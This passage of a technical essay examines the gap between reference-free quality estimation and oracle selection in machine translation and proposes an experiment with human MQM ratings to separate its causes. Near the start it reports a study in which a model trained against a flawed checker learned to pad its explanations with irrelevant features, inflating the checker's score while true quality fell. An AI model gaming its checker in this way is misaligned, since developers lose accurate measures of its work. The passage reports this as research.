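Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same scale in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). In their task, a model explains why an access-control policy allowed or blocked a request. The policy is a small program, so they could compute exactly which features of the request determined the decision. The true score depends on whether the explanation cites those features and leaves out irrelevant ones.

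They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each damaged checker scored the worse of two explanations higher, counting a tie as half an error. A checker that chose at random would have an error rate of 0.5.

| Checker | Chance of preferring the worse explanation |
|---|---|
| Checks only the allow-or-block decision | 0.504 |
| Ignores padding with irrelevant features | 0.208 |
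| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.308 |

The first checker could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones because both usually contain the right decision. Random misreading did little harm at 5%, but at 30% it did more harm than ignoring padding.

When Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model against the padding-blind checker, the model learned to pad, and the number of features it cited rose from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in another. In the first run, the checker's score ended at 0.94 while the true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training against a checker with 15% random misreading also lowered the true score, to 0.68, but that checker's score was even lower, at about 0.52. This low score would have alerted a developer to a problem with the noisy checker,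 whereas the padding-blind checker's score was nearly perfect.

Padding did much less damage in repeat runs with other software and models, though it did some in all ten. Training is also harder on an estimator than selection is, because training makes the exploited behaviour more common, while a selector can pick a padded explanation only if the pool already contains one.

### Speech recognition as a middle case

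A recording has almost only one correct transcript, because the speaker said particular words, but a transcript can still be partly correct. The usual measure, word error rate, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words in the reference. An oracle that picks the transcript with the lowest rate is much less prone to reference bias than one that compares translations with a reference.

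Novosad (2026), in *The Anatomy of the CTC Oracle Gap*, drew 128 candidate transcripts for each recording in a difficult test set of English audiobooks. The recogniser's default output had a word error rate of 5.96%, and the oracle's picks had 3.37%. The best selector reached 5.42%, which closes 21% of the gap. It used MBR decoding and gave more weight to candidates that RoBERTa, a text language model, scored as more plausible English. The 21% isn't strictly a recovery share, because it is measured from the default output, which is a stronger baseline than a random pick.

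In a companion set of recordings, about a third were recoverable, meaning that some candidate beat the default. The selector found the best candidate in only 14% of these, but in 83% its choice was within one word of the best. Most of its errors were therefore failures to distinguish between similar candidates, which is also the hard part of choosing among translations from one model.

The estimators also got worse at ranking as the pool grew. From 4 candidates to 128, the rank correlation between the recogniser's own scores and transcript accuracy fell from 0.57 to 0.27, while the correlation for RoBERTa's scores fell only from 0.58 to 0.46. Novosad suspects that the larger pools contained many near-duplicates, which the recogniser scored differently for reasons unrelated to the words. The normal model would therefore predict too much benefit from a large pool here.

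Even a nearly unique reference has some arbitrary features. On recordings from the European Parliament, the default error rate fell from 21.9% to 18.3% when Novosad removed punctuation, which the recogniser could not produce. A reference can also contain information that is missing from the audio. If a speaker mentions someone called Sean, the oracle can use the reference to rule out "Shaun", but an estimator may have no basis for choosing between the spellings. No estimator can therefore close the whole gap in speech recognition.

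### What does not carry over to translation

Passing programs all count as equally good, so it doesn't matter which one a selector picks. Translation quality comes in degrees, so whether a pool is recoverable depends on the quality threshold. In the invented pool of four translations, choosing B loses 1 MQM point and choosing C loses 5. If only flawless translations counted as successes, both choices would be failures, and the number of failures would be a poor measure of how much quality a reader had lost.

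A sentence can also have many correct translations, all worded differently. Majority voting works in mathematics because correct answers match once a program has simplified them, but selecting translations by agreement requires a similarity metric, which has errors of its own.

Exact answer checks also make mistakes, mainly because their tests are incomplete. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a more thorough version. The original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, an old and weak model, but 31% of those from the stronger GPT-4o. *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026) describes a program that passed all of a benchmark's tests but failed on a newly generated input. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that mathematics checkers can make the opposite error, because they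 often accept only some of the valid answers.

An any-of-k oracle is more likely to select one of these false passes as k grows. If tests accept 5% of wrong programs at random, a pool of five wrong programs has a 23% chance of containing one that passes, and a pool of 32 has an 81% chance. The winner's curse again inflates the oracle's score, which makes the estimator look worse than it is.

**Lucky answers** have a similar effect. Five random guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 76% of the time. *INFUSER* (2026) leaves purely multiple-choice benchmarks out of its any-of-k results for this reason. Guesses are less likely to be right on open-ended questions, but *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) found signs that lucky guesses can greatly inflate any-of-k scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition.

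Lucky correct answers are harder to rule out when the pool of samples is very large. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B almost never solved 44 of the 128 MATH problems. But with up to 10,000 attempts per problem, its any-of-k oracle score was 98% across all 128, so it must have produced the right final answer at least once for about 40 of those 44. Majority-vote accuracy stayed near 43%. The check covered only final answers, so it doesn't show how many of the rare successes came from sound reasoning.

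A stricter count includes a correct answer only if a language-model judge also approves its reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) found that this count differs little from the ordinary one when most answers are right. The average difference was 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 for a newer one.

An estimator that judged reasoning perfectly would still fall short of an any-of-k oracle, because it would have no grounds for choosing an answer that was correct only by luck. This is much less of a problem in translation, where the user wants the text itself and a good translation is just as useful if the model arrived at it by luck.

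## An experiment that would separate the causes

Translation has no exact check, but expert ratings can stand in for one if they cover the right candidates. None of the translation experiments described so far had people rate both the QE pick and the oracle's pick from the same pools. That comparison would show how much quality is lost by selecting with the estimator instead of the oracle, and a few cheaper comparisons would show what causes the loss.

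### The design

Suppose a team reranks with CometKiwi and wants to know what its gap to a COMET oracle means. The experiment has six steps:

1. Draw 32 candidates for each input and save them, so that every rule chooses from the same pool.
2. Commission two references for each input from translators who work separately, start from the source and never see the candidates.
3. Record five picks: one at random, one by QE reranking, one by MBR decoding, and one by the oracle with each reference.
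4. Score the picks with COMET against each reference, and with a third metric unrelated to COMET or CometKiwi.
5. Give one professional translator all the picks for an input, in random order and without labels, and collect MQM ratings.
6. For a few hundred inputs, have two translators independently rate four more candidates, drawn at random from the pool.

The same person should rate all the picks for an input because some translators rate more harshly than others. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated many small evaluations from a large set of MQM ratings and measured how often a repeat evaluation would preserve the order of every pair of systems that the first had found significantly different. For English–German, giving each rater all the outputs for a document roughly doubled that probability compared with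 assigning outputs freely. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives the same advice.

The translator should also see the picks together, since candidates from one model often differ in a single phrase. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) found that raters who see two translations side by side mark shared errors more consistently and are better at recognising when the two are equally good.

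The MBR pick shows how well a selector can do without a human reference. If translators rate it as highly as the oracle's pick but rate the QE pick lower, the estimator rather than the lack of a reference causes the gap.

### What each comparison isolates

The table shows the results this design would produce in four invented cases under the normal model. Each figure is a recovery share, which is the QE pick's gain over a random pick divided by the oracle pick's gain. In all four cases, the recovery share is 50% on the oracle's own metric and reference.

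| Main cause | Same metric, same reference | Same metric, second reference | Unrelated metric | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The estimator is wrong | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| The oracle is biased toward its reference | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The metric has other errors of its own | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| The two scores share mistakes | 50% | 50% | 29% | 29% |

In the first case, the metric's correlation with true quality, a, is 1 and the estimator's, b, is 0.5. In the second and third, a and b are both about 0.71 and the two scores' errors are independent. In the last, a is 0.7, b is 0.2 and the errors have a correlation of about 0.51.

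The second reference reveals reference bias, as in Freitag and colleagues' experiment. The team should select outputs with each reference in turn, score them against the other, and average the results, in case one reference is better.

Human ratings of the quality estimator's pick and the oracle's pick would measure the real loss in quality from selecting without a reference. If that loss is larger than the one COMET measures, the likely reason is that the estimator and COMET make some of the same mistakes.

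The unrelated metric can estimate the same ratio without human ratings. Suppose its correlation with true quality is t and its errors are independent of the errors in the other two scores. On this metric, the QE pick gains tbE and the oracle's pick gains taE, so t cancels and the ratio of the gains is b/a. A weaker metric only makes the estimate noisier.

Finding such a metric is harder. chrF compares wording with a reference, as the oracle does, although it looks unrelated to CometKiwi. Across translations of the same English–Chinese source, Pombal and colleagues report that chrF has a correlation of 0.67 with COMET and only 0.35 with CometKiwi. chrF would therefore probably favour the oracle, though less so if it used the second reference.

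A language-model judge is another option, but it can share mistakes too. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, had four language models score the WMT25 translations into Egyptian Arabic and prompted them to give zero to any translation in the wrong variety. About 60% of the translations were in Modern Standard Arabic, and the models still gave these high scores.

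### Estimating the three correlations

Real pools will mix the four causes, and some of their effects can cancel. Separating them requires the three correlations from the statistical model.

The team can compute c, the correlation between the two scores, from every candidate in every pool, because it requires no ratings. To estimate a and b, the team uses the randomly drawn candidates from step 6. It subtracts each input's average rating from that input's four ratings, does the same with each score, and correlates what remains across all the inputs. The team can't use the five picks instead, because the selection rules chose most of them for their high scores, which would distort the correlations.

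Noise in the ratings lowers a and b but does not affect c. Let R be the correlation between the two translators' ratings, computed within inputs in the same way. If the translators are equally noisy and make independent errors, the measured a and b are their true values multiplied by √R, so dividing by √R corrects them. The table shows the effect on invented measurements when R is 0.25.

| Quantity | Before correction | After correction |
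|---|---|---|
| a (metric and true quality) | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| b (estimator and true quality) | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| c (estimator and metric) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| True quality lost relative to the oracle | 17% | 17% |
| True quality lost relative to a perfect selector | 75% | 50% |
| Correlation between the two scores' errors | 0.46 | 0.29 |

Without the correction, the team would think the estimator was much worse than it is and that the two scores shared more mistakes than they do. Only the loss relative to the oracle would be unaffected.

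Published figures for COMET and CometKiwi show how much can depend on R. Pombal and colleagues' value for c is 0.56, and Agrawal and colleagues' values for a and b are 0.46 and 0.41. With these values, the two metrics' errors would have a correlation of about 0.46 if the ratings were free of noise, but no correlation if R were about 0.34. The figures come from different language pairs and from translations by different systems, so they can't establish how much error the metrics share. An experiment would need to measure R to establish this.

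An R that low is plausible. In Riley and colleagues' data, two raters' rankings of the systems on a single document had an average Kendall correlation of 0.40 for English–German and 0.29 for English–Chinese. For normal variables, these correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.59 and 0.44. Raters would probably agree less when comparing one model's samples for a single segment, because the documents average at least seven segments and the systems differ more than samples from one model do.

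With 300 inputs, four candidates each and two translators, step 6 takes 2,400 ratings. In the invented example, the corrected a and b would each have a standard error of about 0.07. The standard errors would probably be somewhat larger in practice because MQM scores are skewed. The correction is too small if both translators overlook the same errors, because that raises R without making the ratings more accurate.

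### How many inputs the experiment needs

A difference of 0.2 MQM points amounts to one extra minor error in every five inputs, or one extra major error in every 25. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of inputs needed to detect such a difference. When the same inputs serve for both picks, it simplifies to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / δ²

Here δ is the difference to detect and s is the standard deviation, across inputs, of the difference between the two picks' ratings. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ and a 5% chance of a false alarm.

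Kovacs and colleagues don't state s, but their significance levels give a range for it. Over 2,400 inputs, their QE picks had 0.25 points more error than greedy decoding, with a p-value between 0.001 and 0.01, which puts s between about 3.7 and 4.8. Their best ensemble differed from greedy decoding by the same amount with a smaller p-value, so its s was below about 3.7. Given these values, 4 is a reasonable assumption for s.

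*Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (Saldías, Foster and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar range. It reports how far the average rating of a random sample of segments differs from the average for the whole set. The results imply that one rater's scores for one system have a standard deviation of about 3 for English–German and 6 for Chinese–English. If the ratings of two picks for the same input have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between them has the same standard deviation as a single rating.

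| Assumed s | Inputs needed to detect 0.2 points | Smallest difference detectable with 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,770 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 3,140 | 0.35 |
| 6 | 7,060 | 0.53 |

With s = 4, the team needs about 3,140 inputs, or 15,700 ratings at five picks per input. That is expensive but feasible, since Kovacs and colleagues collected 29,600 ratings across six language pairs. When two rules choose the same candidate, the translator needs to rate it only once.

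Riley and colleagues also found that rating each item once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many items twice. The team should therefore spend its money on more inputs rather than repeat ratings, except for the candidates in step 6.

The team would need more inputs because segments from the same document are not independent. Miller shows how to widen the standard error to allow for this. If each document supplied five segments and their differences had a correlation of 0.1, the team would need about 4,400 inputs instead of 3,140.

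The translators are also only a sample of possible translators. *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), which examines benchmarks for emotional text generation, compares eight systems using three annotators. In a paired test over items, 19 of the 28 pairs of systems differed significantly, but none did in a test that treated the annotators as the sample. These results show how much a conclusion can depend on who does the rating, but they don't show that the systems were equal, because the second test could hardly have detected a difference with only three annotators.

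Suppose the translation team hires six translators whose average preferences between the two picks vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The chance of detecting a 0.2-point difference then falls from 80% to about 45%, and adding inputs could not raise it above about 69%. Spreading the work evenly over more translators would help more than adding inputs.

The difference may also consist mostly of minor errors, which people find hardest to agree on. On WMT23 data, Almaghout and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of human raters on errors of the same severity. The F1 score was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. The team could instead use error span annotation, in which raters mark errors by severity and then give an overall score themselves. *Error Span Annotation* (2024) reports better agreement than with MQM, but the scale is different, so the team would have to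 choose a new target difference.

An automatic metric can reduce the number of human ratings needed. The team uses it to score both picks for a large set of inputs but has translators rate only some of them. If the metric's average difference between the picks is higher in the rated sample than in the whole set, the sample probably overstates the difference by chance, and the team lowers the human average in proportion to how well the metric and human differences correlate. This technique, called a control variate, works even with a biased metric, as long as the metric correlates with the ratings. The technique corrects only for chance in which inputs the translators rated.

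Saldías and colleagues combined it with sampling evenly across documents to estimate one system's average score, and reduced the average error by 7% for English–German and 21% for Chinese–English. The reduction would probably be smaller for the difference between two picks, where metrics and people agree less. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (2022) concludes that such techniques aren't enough for comparing whole systems and that evaluators need to collect many more judgments.

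### MintAdjust as a partial substitute

A team that can't afford the ratings could use MintAdjust, Pombal and colleagues' method for correcting a metric that helped to choose the outputs it is scoring. It has three steps:

1. Take translations that nobody selected with a metric, and score them with COMET and several other metrics.
2. Train a model to predict each translation's COMET score from its other scores.
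3. Apply that model to the outputs chosen with COMET, and use the predicted score in place of the real one.

If selection has inflated the COMET score more than the others, the prediction should be lower than the actual COMET score and closer to the usual score for a translation of that quality. To apply this to the measured gap, the team could train the model on random candidates and use it on both picks.

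Pombal and colleagues tested the method on 11 language pairs from WMT24, where the Tower system had used MBR decoding with COMET. They trained a random forest on Tower's greedy translations and checked how well the adjusted scores agreed with human raters when comparing Tower with other systems.

| Scorer | Systems, all comparisons | Systems, strongest rivals only | Translations, all comparisons | Translations, strongest rivals only |
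|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET | 0.828 | 0.678 | 0.496 | 0.446 |
| XCOMET | 0.820 | 0.648 | 0.497 | 0.451 |
| MetricX | 0.822 | 0.652 | 0.487 | 0.439 |
| MintAdjust | 0.828 | 0.685 | 0.496 | 0.455 |

The gains over unadjusted COMET are tiny and appear only against the strongest rivals. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems' translations reached 0.866 in the first column. However, it was the best of 18 versions tested on the same data, so that score is probably an overestimate.

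MintAdjust can't remove an error that all its metrics share. Pombal and colleagues acknowledge that selection also distorts the scores MintAdjust uses as inputs, though less than it distorts COMET's. If those metrics use the oracle's reference, the predicted score also keeps some of the reference bias. Because the method learns to predict COMET rather than human ratings, even a perfect version would reproduce COMET's ordinary errors. MintAdjust could help show that a gap is inflated, but it can't measure how much true quality the estimator loses.

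### What public data already allow

The best starting point is the data from the experiment with 1,000 samples per sentence. Freitag and colleagues released their candidate lists and human ratings, and the English–German test set has 1,002 segments with two human references. A team could draw pools of 32 from each list, select an output from each pool with a current estimator, and fill in the first three columns of the table of causes without hiring anyone. It could also repeat the analysis at other pool sizes.

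The human column would still need new ratings, because the published ones cover beam search, several kinds of MBR decoding and the picks of two old estimators, but not the oracle's picks. Rating five picks for every segment would take about 5,000 ratings. With s = 4, this could detect a difference of about 0.35 points, roughly the difference raters found between beam search (2.03) and MBR decoding with the newer version of BLEURT (1.66). The samples come from a 2021 translation model, so the answer might not hold for a modern one.

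Riley and colleagues' public dataset is better for measuring rater noise. It contains nearly 140,000 segment ratings for English–German and English–Chinese, with three professional translators rating every output. The English–German part includes three systems that used MBR decoding with BLEU, BLEURT and COMET. Their average error ranged from 1.05 to 1.18, so even a study that could detect a difference of 0.2 points might not separate them. The WMT23 ratings that Almaghout and colleagues used also include three independent rounds of rating, for English–German and Chinese–English.

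A team could get realistic values of R and s from these datasets before paying for new ratings. The datasets can't replace step 6, because their translations come from different systems.
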